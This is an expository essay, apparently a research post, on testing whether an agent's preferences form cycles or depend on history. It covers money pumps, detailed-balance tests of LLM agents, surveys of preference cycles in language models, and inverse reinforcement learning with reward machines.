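Suppose an agent pays $1 to go from A to B, $1 to go from B to C, and $1 to go from C back to A. If it makes each move only to reach a better place, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility, then

u(B) − 1 > u(A),  u(C) − 1 > u(B),  u(A) − 1 > u(C)

Adding the three inequalities cancels the utilities and leaves −3 > 0, which is impossible, so the agent can't be maximising a ranking of end states. Someone who sold it these moves could repeat the circuit until the agent ran out of money. This is a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one but that together leave it worse off.

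The argument depends on the agent's willingness to pay. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, holds that anyone who strictly prefers X to Y must prefer it by some margin, and so should pay some price, however small, to get X instead of Y. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* considers an agent whose cyclic preferences are too weak to make it pay even a tiny amount. It would go round the cycle for free as often as someone offered, but in practice it is almost the same as an agent indifferent between the three places.

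An agent with consistent preferences may also repeat a costly circuit because it earns something at every stop. A security robot that pays $1 to reach each room and earns $2 for inspecting it profits from circling, and its reward is Markovian. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) describes a trained trading agent that behaves like this. It buys shares for about 26 days, buys and sells at the same time for about 38, sells off its holding over about 130, and then waits about 28 days for the price to settle. It completed an average of nine such cycles in 2,000 days and earned an average return of 37.7%. Its holding and the share price return to roughly where they started, but the agent is richer each time, so the loop closes only if the experimenter leaves money out of the state.

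The agent may also like the loop itself, as Ngo's traveller might. If it likes each move, a Markovian reward for those moves is enough to explain its behaviour. If it values only completing the whole loop, it has to keep track of where it has been, and its preference is over histories.

An experimenter could rule out both explanations by using tickets instead of trips. The agent holds a ticket to spend tomorrow at A and can pay $1 to swap it for a ticket to another place, then swap again at the same price. While it trades, it doesn't travel or earn anything from visits. If it still pays $3 to end up with the ticket it started with, its preferences between the places are probably cyclic, unless it enjoys trading.

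### How memory can protect an agent

An agent can also be open to exploitation because it has no preference between some options. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley imagines an agent that has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, even when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. The agent might swap the egg for the album, then the album for the same egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but together they leave it a dollar worse off.

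Thornley's proposed rule prevents this by forbidding the agent to choose any option it considers strictly worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, the agent won't accept the egg minus a dollar, so it keeps the album.

Following the rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will face, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down A in order to choose between B and C, and the rule then forbids B because A is better than B. The agent has to take C, which goes against its preferences only if B is better than C. But then A would also be better than C, and an agent that looked ahead would not have turned down A for two worse options.

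The rule makes the agent's choices depend on its past. An agent that received the album as a gift can swap it for the egg minus a dollar, but an agent that gave up the egg for the album cannot. Both hold the same album and face the same offer, so a matched-state test would find a difference. Yet neither agent needs to care about its past for its own sake, because the rule uses the past only to keep the agent from ending up with something worse than it could have had.

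Thornley designed the rule for gaps, and it doesn't work as well for cyclic preferences. Suppose an agent will pay $1 to move from A to B, from B to C, and from C to A. A trader sells it B and then offers C. The rule forbids C, because the agent turned down A and prefers A to C. The agent therefore keeps B and has lost only $1, but it has acted against its preference for C over B. If the trader offers C again, the rule forbids both options, because the agent has now also turned down C, which it prefers to B. Memory can still limit the agent's losses, so a failed attempt to exploit it doesn't show that its preferences are free of cycles.

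### A formula for loops

Most trained agents act partly at random, so researchers need a version of the test that uses probabilities. Let P(i→j) be the probability that an agent in state i moves next to state j. Suppose each state has a number V, called its potential, with lower values for states the agent tends to move towards, such that

ln[P(i→j) / P(j→i)] = V(i) − V(j)

Around a closed loop, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels:

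Σ ln[P(i→j) / P(j→i)] = 0

Physicists call this condition detailed balance. In the long run, an agent that satisfies it moves from state i to state j as often as from j to i, for every pair of states. The table gives the transition probabilities of two agents that differ in only one move. Each agent stays in its current state the rest of the time.

| Move | Ranked agent | Circling agent |
|---|---|---|
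| A to B | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B to A | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B to C | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C to B | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C to A | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A to C | 0.6 | 0.06 |

For the loop from A to B to C and back to A, the ranked agent's sum is

ln(0.3/0.1) + ln(0.2/0.1) + ln(0.1/0.6) = ln(3 × 2 × 1/6) = 0

A single ranking therefore fits its moves, with C the most attractive state and A the least. In the long run it spends 60% of its time at C, 30% at B and 10% at A. The circling agent's sum is

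ln(0.3/0.1) + ln(0.2/0.1) + ln(0.1/0.06) = ln 10 ≈ 2.3

Starting from A, the agent is ten times as likely to go round the loop in three moves in this direction as in the other. Over a long run, it completes a net average of about one circuit every 34 steps, which no potential can explain.

Both agents choose their next move using only their current state, so the test has detected a difference in ranking between two agents without memory. It can also miss memory. For example, an agent might toss a coin at the start of each episode and then keep going clockwise or anticlockwise until the end. Its next move from any state depends entirely on the one before, but averaged over many episodes, it moves equally often in each direction between every pair of states, so its sum is zero.

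### Do language models satisfy the formula?

Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, applied the formula to language models that repeatedly turn one output into another. In one task, the model sees a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1 and Z = 26) and has to produce another such word, such as BUZZY from WIZARDS. In about 20,000 attempts, GPT-5 nano produced 645 different words, enough to check 140 loops of three words. The sums around these loops were consistent with zero within sampling error.

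In a separate task, an agent that used several language models proposed formulas to fit a dataset. The researchers recorded 50,228 transitions between 7,484 formulas and checked 620 loops of three formulas. The result was similar. They also estimated a potential for every state and compared differences in potential with the observed log ratios. The correlation was 0.92 for the formulas and 0.77 for GPT-5 nano's words.

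Some correlation is inevitable because the researchers estimated the potentials from the same transitions. They therefore calculated two benchmarks for each task, one by scrambling where the transitions led and the other by simulating an agent that satisfies detailed balance. They also tested agents whose states were random strings of digits, which had no meaning for the model to use.

| Task | Pairs of states | Correlation | Scrambled | Simulated balance |
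|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting formulas | 1,317 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Words adding up to 100 | 329 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words starting with S | 240 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Numbers whose digits add up to 15 | 15 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Words whose sum is divisible by 10 | 7 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Random strings, GPT-5 nano | 455 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Random strings, Qwen 2.5 | 172 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

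The tasks with meaningful states came closer to detailed balance than the random strings did, so the condition doesn't hold automatically. But none reached the simulated benchmark, and two had very few pairs.

The loop sums are also imprecise. GPT-5 nano's 19,968 transitions covered 9,473 different moves, or about two observations per move. If an experimenter sees each move in a three-state loop only twice in each direction, the sum has a standard error of about 1.7. The circling agent's sum of 2.3 would then be hard to distinguish from zero in a single loop. The test might also exclude strongly one-way circuits, because its formula needs at least one observation of each move in each direction. Song and colleagues checked the one-way moves separately and found that most were consistent with reverse moves too rare to observe.

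Song and colleagues interpret the potential as the model's overall sense of how far each state is from the goal. But a model would produce the same result if it ignored the word in the prompt and drew its answer from a fixed list, giving word j with probability p(j). Each log ratio would then be ln[p(j)/p(i)], and the sum around any loop would be exactly zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved rather like this in the word task. Whenever the prompt word was PERSONAL, PROBLEM or DISCIPLINE, it answered ATTITUDE, more than 9,300 times in all. A potential could therefore reflect which outputs a model is most likely to produce rather than which ones it judges to be better. In the formula task, formulas with a lower potential did not necessarily fit the data better.

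The study also can't rule out history dependence. In the word task, the model sees only the current word, so its choices could not depend on how it reached that word. Song and colleagues argue that this is realistic, because agents often run longer than their context window and have to condense their past. A matched-state test could check whether history matters by showing the model different earlier words before the same current word.

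### How often do language models' preferences form cycles?

Other researchers look for loops in models' answers to questions about pairs of options. If a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, its preferences form a cycle. When answers vary, researchers calculate the probability of getting a cycle in either direction from three independent answers:

P(A over B) P(B over C) P(C over A) + P(B over A) P(C over B) P(A over C)

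*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) averages this probability over 1,000 sets of three options. A model that answered at random would score 25%.

*Utility Engineering* asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot. The probability of a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, fell sharply as models became more capable, and dropped below 1% for the largest. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested 20 models on questions from Quora and found a similar trend, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycles.

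A low cycle probability requires firm preferences as well as consistent ones. Suppose a model ranks A above B above C, but only weakly, choosing A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. Its cycle probability is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.22

which is almost as high as for random answers. *Utility Engineering* also found that larger models had firmer preferences, so part of the fall in cycles may have come from firmness.

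Position bias can also create cycles. A model that always picks the first option will seem to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if the experimenter lists the pairs in that order. For a second set of questions, about work tasks, *AI Revealed Preferences* excluded models with strong position biases. Among the remaining 13, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.25, too weak to distinguish from zero. The paper argues for using the results from all models, because choices that form a cycle are incoherent whatever their cause. Including all models is reasonable for judging how reliable a model is, but a cycle caused by the order of the options is little evidence of what the model values.

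Cycle rates vary between models and tasks. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) had models judge which of two long answers to a question was better. GPT-4o's judgements formed cycles 4.7% of the time, compared with 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Llama 2 and 3. Their choices were generally transitive, and violations occurred only in versions trained for chat or to follow instructions.

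### Are the cycles just noise?

Suppose a model has one ranking and some random noise in its choices. If it chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models for this pattern. For nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were too large for one ranking with independent noise to explain. They remained significant even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options fixed.

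In one task, the models had to decide which of two people a runaway car should hit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Models' choices also formed cycles when they compared the populations of US cities. Those populations have a correct ranking, so cycles can come from confused knowledge as well as from conflicting values.

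Chawla and colleagues propose that a model may switch between several consistent rankings. Suppose it uses each of these a third of the time:

A > B > C,  B > C > A,  C > A > B

Suppose a model follows three rankings equally often, one placing A above B above C, another B above C above A, and the third C above A above B. Each ranking is consistent, but together they produce a cycle in which the model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each. A mixture of this kind often predicted choices the researchers had held back better than a single ranking did. The moral choices of gpt-oss-20b fitted the equivalent of nearly four equally common rankings. For Gemma 4 31B, one ranking was enough to describe the moral choices, but the choices about jokes required about three. In tests on artificial data, the method reliably recovered up to four rankings but was less accurate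 with five, so the estimate of 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B's moral choices is less certain.

Averaging can also hide cycles. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. They used six levels of severity and presented the options in both orders, giving 60 sets of choices. A single ranking fitted 36 sets when it had to match the majority choice for each pair, but only 8 when it had to match at least 90% of choices. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or the pattern of violations.

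When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models appeared to have a clear and similar moral ranking. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that ranking matched none of the individual sets. A small example shows how averaging can do this:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 80% | 80% | 40% | Cycle |
| Set 2 | 40% | 40% | 90% | Opposite cycle |
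| Average | 60% | 60% | 65% | A, then B, then C |

*Utility Engineering* also averages over both orders, so its low cycle rates describe the averaged preferences and may not hold for a model's answers in either order alone. Wasson and colleagues read the models' preferences from the first token of their answers, with reasoning switched off. Models that reason first may be more consistent. Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that, in the study by Tak and colleagues, models that used more reasoning tokens violated the classical conditions for rational preference less often.

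None of these experiments gives the model a history that could affect its choice, so the rate of cycles, high or low, can't be evidence about whether the model has preferences over histories.

### Can a trader exploit a language model?

A cycle in a model's separate answers shows where a trader might try to exploit it, but not whether the attempt would succeed. Andrews, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper reported in 2025 that language models' cyclic preferences leave them open to money pumps.

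Economists can also calculate how much a trader could make from a buyer's inconsistent purchases. Suppose apples cost $2 and pears $1 on odd days, and the prices swap on even days. A model buys four apples for $8 on odd days, when four pears would cost $4, and four pears for $8 on even days, when four apples would cost $4. No single ranking fits both purchases, because the first implies the model prefers four apples to four pears and the second implies the reverse. A trader who bought each fruit on its cheap day and sold it to the model on its expensive day would make $8 from every $16 the model spent. Real models have been much more consistent on simple tasks. Andrews cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 divided a budget between two goods and scored above 0.997 on average, where 1 means that its choices fit a single utility function. That is higher than people score in similar experiments,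 although tests with only two goods and few budgets can miss inconsistencies.

A bettor can also exploit a model's inconsistent beliefs. If a model gives a 60% chance to rain and a 50% chance to no rain, and will buy bets at those prices, it pays $1.10 for bets that together return $1. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated the largest guaranteed profit a bettor could make from models' forecasts about stock returns. They found substantial incoherence, and adding irrelevant details to the question could increase it tenfold. These losses come from inconsistent probabilities, so they don't show that the model's preferences form a cycle.

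Calculating a profit from separate answers leaves out the agent's memory. In a real series of trades, the model could use the record of its earlier purchases to avoid paying for something it had just given up. An experimenter could test this by finding a cycle in a model's answers, giving the model some money and a ticket for A, and offering the trades one at a time. The model would see its earlier trades in one version and only its current ticket and balance in the other. If it kept paying only when the record was hidden, the record would be protecting it from exploitation. Its choices would depend on its history, but the simplest explanation would be a preference for keeping its money.

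## Can a history-dependent goal be recovered from observed behaviour?

Loop tests can't show whether an agent's goal refers to the past. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a way to infer a goal from a record of an agent's states and actions, by finding a reward that would make those actions good choices. Most IRL methods search only for Markovian rewards, but some newer ones can also find rewards that depend on past events.

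### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Behaviour never determines a reward completely. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits anything an agent does. Doubling every reward makes no difference to an agent that always picks the best action. An experimenter can also choose any number φ(s) for each state and add γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a run with no end, the additions come to

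[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + … = −φ(s₀)

because every later term cancels. The total depends only on the starting state, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the best policy as it was.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can recover at most a family of rewards that lead to the same behaviour. To find out whether an agent's goal depends on history, an experimenter needs to know whether that family contains a Markovian reward.

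### A reward machine for fetching coffee

A reward machine has a finite set of memory states, including one starting state, and a finite set of event labels. When event l happens in memory state u, the rule δ(u, l) gives the next memory state and the rule ρ(u, l) gives the reward. A separate labelling function maps each location to the event that happens there.

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of five tiles, with a coffee machine on tile 1 and an office on tile 5. It earns 1 for reaching the office after visiting the coffee machine, and the run then ends. Two memory states are enough:

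| Memory state | Event | Next memory state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | Coffee machine | Coffee fetched | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Anything else | No coffee yet | 0 |
| Coffee fetched | Office | Run ends | 1 |
| Coffee fetched | Anything else | Coffee fetched | 0 |

The robot starts on tile 3, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. If it goes left first, it can finish in six steps, which is worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If it goes right first, it needs eight steps, worth 0.48. Once it returns to tile 3 with the coffee, going right takes two steps and is worth 0.90, while going left takes four and is worth 0.73. The better move on tile 3 is therefore left before fetching the coffee and right afterwards.

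A reward that depends only on tiles gives each move on tile 3 a single value, so it can't make left better on one visit and right better on the next. Both moves can be optimal only if they are equally good.

Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022), in *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared IRL methods on five tasks in a simulated office. Two standard methods, which do not account for history, learned the simplest task, which was to reach one location. Both failed at the other four, which were to deliver coffee, deliver mail, deliver both, and patrol four locations in order. A method that first learned an automaton from the demonstrations, then fitted rewards to each of the automaton's memory states, succeeded at all four.

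### Searching for the most probable machine

Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, look for the reward machine that best explains an expert's behaviour. Their data consist of the expert's location sᵢ at each step, the events λᵢ it has seen so far, and its action aᵢ. Any candidate machine R turns the events into a memory state, so the researchers can calculate the Q-value of each action under that machine. They assume that the expert prefers better actions but sometimes makes mistakes:

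P(aᵢ | sᵢ, λᵢ, R) = exp[αQ(sᵢ, λᵢ, aᵢ, R)] / Σₐ exp[αQ(sᵢ, λᵢ, a, R)]

A higher α means fewer mistakes. Multiplying these probabilities over the whole record gives the likelihood of the machine. By Bayes' rule, the machine's posterior probability is proportional to this likelihood times its prior probability. The prior is higher for machines that rarely change state and rarely give a reward.

Suppose the coffee robot makes ten runs and always takes the better move on tile 3, 20 moves in all. With α = 50, the value Topper and colleagues used, the coffee machine gives these 20 moves a joint probability of about 0.96. A reward over tiles does best by giving each move a 50% chance, which makes the joint probability about one in a million.

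If α were 1, the coffee machine's likelihood would be only about four times that of the best tile reward. Topper and colleagues warn that if α is too low, some machines will look more plausible than the true one despite fitting the data worse. The score then depends mainly on the total size of the gaps between Q-values, so large gaps for some choices can offset a machine's poor fit to others.

With three memory states, three events and two possible rewards, there are 6⁹, or about 10 million, ways to fill in the two rules, which is too many machines to check them all. The researchers therefore use simulated annealing. They start with a random machine, change some of its entries at random, and always accept the new machine if it scores better. They sometimes accept a worse one too, so that the search can escape from a poor region, but less often as the search goes on. They run the search three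 times and keep the machine with the highest score.

To test the result, they trained a new agent on the inferred reward and compared its average true reward with the expert's over 100 episodes.

| Task | Memory states | Expert | New agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge, avoiding lava and drying off if wet | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Deliver coffee without touching decorations | 3 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Deliver coffee, with strong coffee worth twice as much as weak | 4 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

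The new agent could beat the expert because the researchers had made the expert noisy. In the last task, the new agent earned as much as an agent that delivers strong coffee every time. These results show that the inferred machine leads to the right behaviour on the same grid, but a different machine might do that too.

Topper and colleagues say in their abstract that their method compares favourably with an existing one, but they never ran the existing method. They judged it too slow because it has to compare every pair of candidate goals. It had previously handled 930 candidates, whereas their tasks had millions. Their method also needs a lot of information in advance, including the number of memory states, the possible reward values, and how actions change the agent's location.

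### How much behaviour is enough?

In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) ask what data would guarantee that an observer recovers the goal correctly. They assume the observer knows the agent's probability of taking each action at each location after every possible sequence of events up to some length. The observer doesn't see the rewards or the reward machine's memory state. The agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, so it has a single best policy, which gives every action a nonzero probability.

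Their method relies on the fact that if the agent acts differently at the same location after two sequences of events, those sequences must have led to different memory states. Each such pair is a matched-state test in which history made a difference. The researchers give all the pairs to a logical constraint solver, which tries machines with one memory state, then two, and so on, until it finds one that sends the two sequences in every pair to different memory states. A standard IRL method then fills in the rewards.

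If there are |S| locations and both the true machine and the candidate have at most u memory states, event sequences of length |S|u² are enough to expose any error in the candidate. Suppose the observer runs the two machines side by side. Each step combines a location, a true memory state and a candidate memory state, so there are at most |S|u² combinations. A longer history must repeat one, and the observer can cut the events between the repeats and still reach the same final combination. Any longer history that exposes an error therefore has a shorter version that exposes it too.

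For 16 locations and four memory states, this limit is 256 events, but much shorter histories can be enough. In a patrol task of that size, sequences of six events left only six possible structures for the machine, all of them the true structure with its memory states renamed.

The recovered machine is guaranteed to be policy-equivalent to the true one, meaning that both lead to the same action probabilities after every possible sequence of events. They may still differ in other ways. In one example, a robot has to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another while avoiding a bad one. Success gives a reward of 1 per step forever, while the bad arrangement gives 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. After either outcome, the robot can no longer affect its reward, so it moves at random. With four memory states, the true number, more than 1,000 machine structures fitted the behaviour. The smallest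 machine that fitted had three states because it treated success and failure as the same state.

The smaller machine can still account for the robot avoiding failure, because it can give different rewards on entering the shared state. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 per step forever has a discounted total of 10, so a single reward of 10 on success would produce the same behaviour. We can't tell from the robot's actions whether it values having the blocks in the right arrangement or the moment of completing it.

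Asking about the outcomes directly could help. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents a method that infers an automaton by asking a teacher which of two sequences is better. The method finds the smallest correct automaton in a manageable number of questions, but the teacher also has to check each proposed automaton and correct its errors. A language model could make the comparisons, but the guarantee assumes consistent answers, and models' answers often change with the order of the options.

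The published version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), extends the results to cases where the observer has only demonstrations of the policy. Its examples include a robotic arm and data from real mice.

### Learning the events as well

These methods require someone to specify which locations count as events. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes this requirement. Its program receives only sequences of locations and the agent's action probabilities after each one, and must infer both which locations matter and how the memory works. The same limit of |S|u² applies, but to the number of locations in the sequence.

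The program was tested on two tasks in a 4 × 4 grid. In one, the agent moves between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. In the other, it patrols four rooms in order. Given histories of up to nine locations, the program recovered the correct events and memory structure in both tasks, though not their names.

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so the researchers also developed a way to choose which ones to examine. The program starts with short histories and collects many candidate machines that fit them. It looks for pairs of longer histories that end at the same location and split the candidates as evenly as possible over whether both lead to the same memory state. It then checks how the agent acts after each history. If the actions differ, it can discard every candidate that predicted the same memory state.

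In the pickup task, this method reached the right answer in all 15 trials by the time histories were 12 locations long. Choosing pairs at random ruled out almost nothing, even by length 20. In the patrol task, 96.6% of 30 trials succeeded by length 13, while random choice still left an average of 378 candidates. The table compares what the patrol task required with and without selection.

| | All histories up to length 9 | Selected histories up to length 13 |
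|---|---|---|
| Pairs that acted differently | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for those pairs | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Running time | 2 hours | 59 minutes |

Selection greatly reduces the memory required but only halves the running time, and these results are for a world with only 16 locations. The method also assumes a finite set of states and actions, and exact knowledge of an optimal agent's action probabilities. Shehab and colleagues call it a foundational step, not a complete practical solution.

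### A preference, a missing fact or a routine?

A machine recovered from behaviour shows what the agent has to remember, but not why. Shehab and colleagues note that an agent may need memory to track hidden facts about the world, or because its task depends on what it has already done. Their method assumes the second reason.

An agent that uses memory to track hidden parts of its environment can behave exactly like one whose goal depends on history. Saqur and colleagues describe an earlier result that an automaton can replace the hidden part of the environment if the agent has only finitely many possible belief states and the event labels are suitable. The latest observation and the automaton's memory state then contain everything relevant. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses separate machines for the reward and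 for the environment's changes, which at least keeps the two kinds of memory separate in the model.

The coffee robot's behaviour has three possible explanations. The robot may want coffee in the office, which is a preference over states. In that case, the reward machine's two memory states may only record whether the robot is carrying coffee, which the list of tiles left out. The robot might instead want to visit the coffee machine before the office, whatever happens to the coffee, or it might just follow a memorised route. It would make the same moves in ordinary runs in all three cases, so the same two-state reward machine would fit.

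The model of mistakes doesn't help with the third robot. Topper and colleagues treat mistakes as random and less likely when they cost more, so a systematic habit ends up in the inferred reward. The experimenter has to change the situation instead:

| Change | Wants coffee in the office | Wants to visit the machine first | Follows a route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts on tile 3 with a full cup | Goes to the office | Goes to the coffee machine | Goes left |
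| Loses its coffee on the way to the office | Returns to the coffee machine | Continues to the office | Continues right |
| Coffee machine and office swap places before the run | Goes right first | Goes right first | Goes left first |

The first two changes distinguish the state-based preference from the history-dependent one, and the third reveals the memorised route. The changes work only if the robot notices them and training has prepared it to respond.

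Behaviour that ignores history is ambiguous too. Any Markovian reward is also a reward machine with one memory state, so both kinds of reward fit. We can also let φ(s) depend on past events as well as the state. The additions still cancel, so the reward depends on history but the agent's choices don't. We can therefore prove from behaviour that a Markovian reward is enough to explain what an agent did, but never that its reward is Markovian.

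### Comparing rewards with and without memory

Because reward machines include all Markovian rewards over the same events, the best machine always fits a given record at least as well. A fair comparison has to charge for the extra memory. One common score is

ln L − (k/2) ln N

where L is the likelihood of the observed choices, k is the number of adjustable quantities in the model and N is the number of choices. For the coffee robot's 20 moves on tile 3, ln L is about −0.04 with the machine and −13.9 with the best tile reward. If the second memory state adds four adjustable quantities, it costs 2 × ln 20, or 6.0, so the machine still wins by 7.8. After only two runs, with four moves on tile 3, the gain and the cost would be about equal.

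The experimenter should also hold out some histories that differ in kind from those used in the fit, and see which model predicts them better. Suppose another robot starts by going left and then keeps moving in the same direction until it reaches a wall. On tile 3 it behaves just like the coffee robot, so more runs of the same type won't distinguish them. But the experimenter could wait until the robot has fetched the coffee, move it to tile 4, and make it step left onto tile 3. The coffee robot should now turn right, while the other one should keep going left.

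Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, compared state-based and history-based rewards as models of mouse behaviour. In their model, a mouse switches between hidden modes, such as seeking water or exploring, each with its own reward. In one version the reward depends on the mouse's current location, and in another it also depends on its previous location. They fitted each version to 80% of the recordings and tested its predictions on the rest.

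In the first dataset, ten thirsty mice explored a maze with 127 locations for seven hours. The version that included the previous location predicted the mice's movements better, and adding one or two more past locations improved the predictions further. In the exploring mode, the inferred reward was 0.7 for reaching the water port from elsewhere, 0.4 for staying there and 1.0 for leaving.

This result doesn't show that the mice cared about where they had been. The port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had good reason to leave. A state that included the time since the last drink might explain this behaviour without the previous location. Ke and colleagues also suggest that longer histories helped because the mice didn't know the whole maze. The hidden modes carry some memory from one step to the next, so even the simpler version was not purely a reward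 over locations.

In the second dataset, mice wandered around an empty arena, and the state was their current type of behaviour, such as grooming or sniffing. This time, adding the previous state to the reward made the predictions worse. Ke and colleagues conclude that the behaviour depended only on the current state, but they note that their data processing had removed timing information, which may have hidden an effect of history. The result still shows that a test on new data can favour the simpler reward, even though the more complex one always fits the original data at least as well.

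### What would it take to test a trained network?

In the grid experiments by Topper and colleagues and by Shehab and colleagues, the expert pursued a reward that the researchers had written. These experiments show that the methods can recover a known goal from optimal or slightly noisy behaviour, but they don't show what a neural network learns from training. The Preference-Behavior Model infers what language models value, but it has no term for a goal about the past.

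A trained network would break one of the main assumptions of Shehab and colleagues' basic method, which assigns two histories to different memory states whenever their action probabilities differ at all. Irrelevant history affects both the arcade agents and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, so the method, applied literally, could need a new memory state for almost every history. Most of those states would record quirks of the network. An experimenter would need to ignore differences in action probabilities that are no larger than those produced by irrelevant histories.

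For a coding agent, the experimenter could pick a few events, such as a failed test or a rejected plan, and build histories that combine them differently but end with the same files and the same stated facts. If the agent's choices fell into two clear groups, a machine with two memory states would describe them. The experimenter could then use that machine to predict the agent's choices after new combinations of events, in new projects where a memorised routine would lead to a different action.
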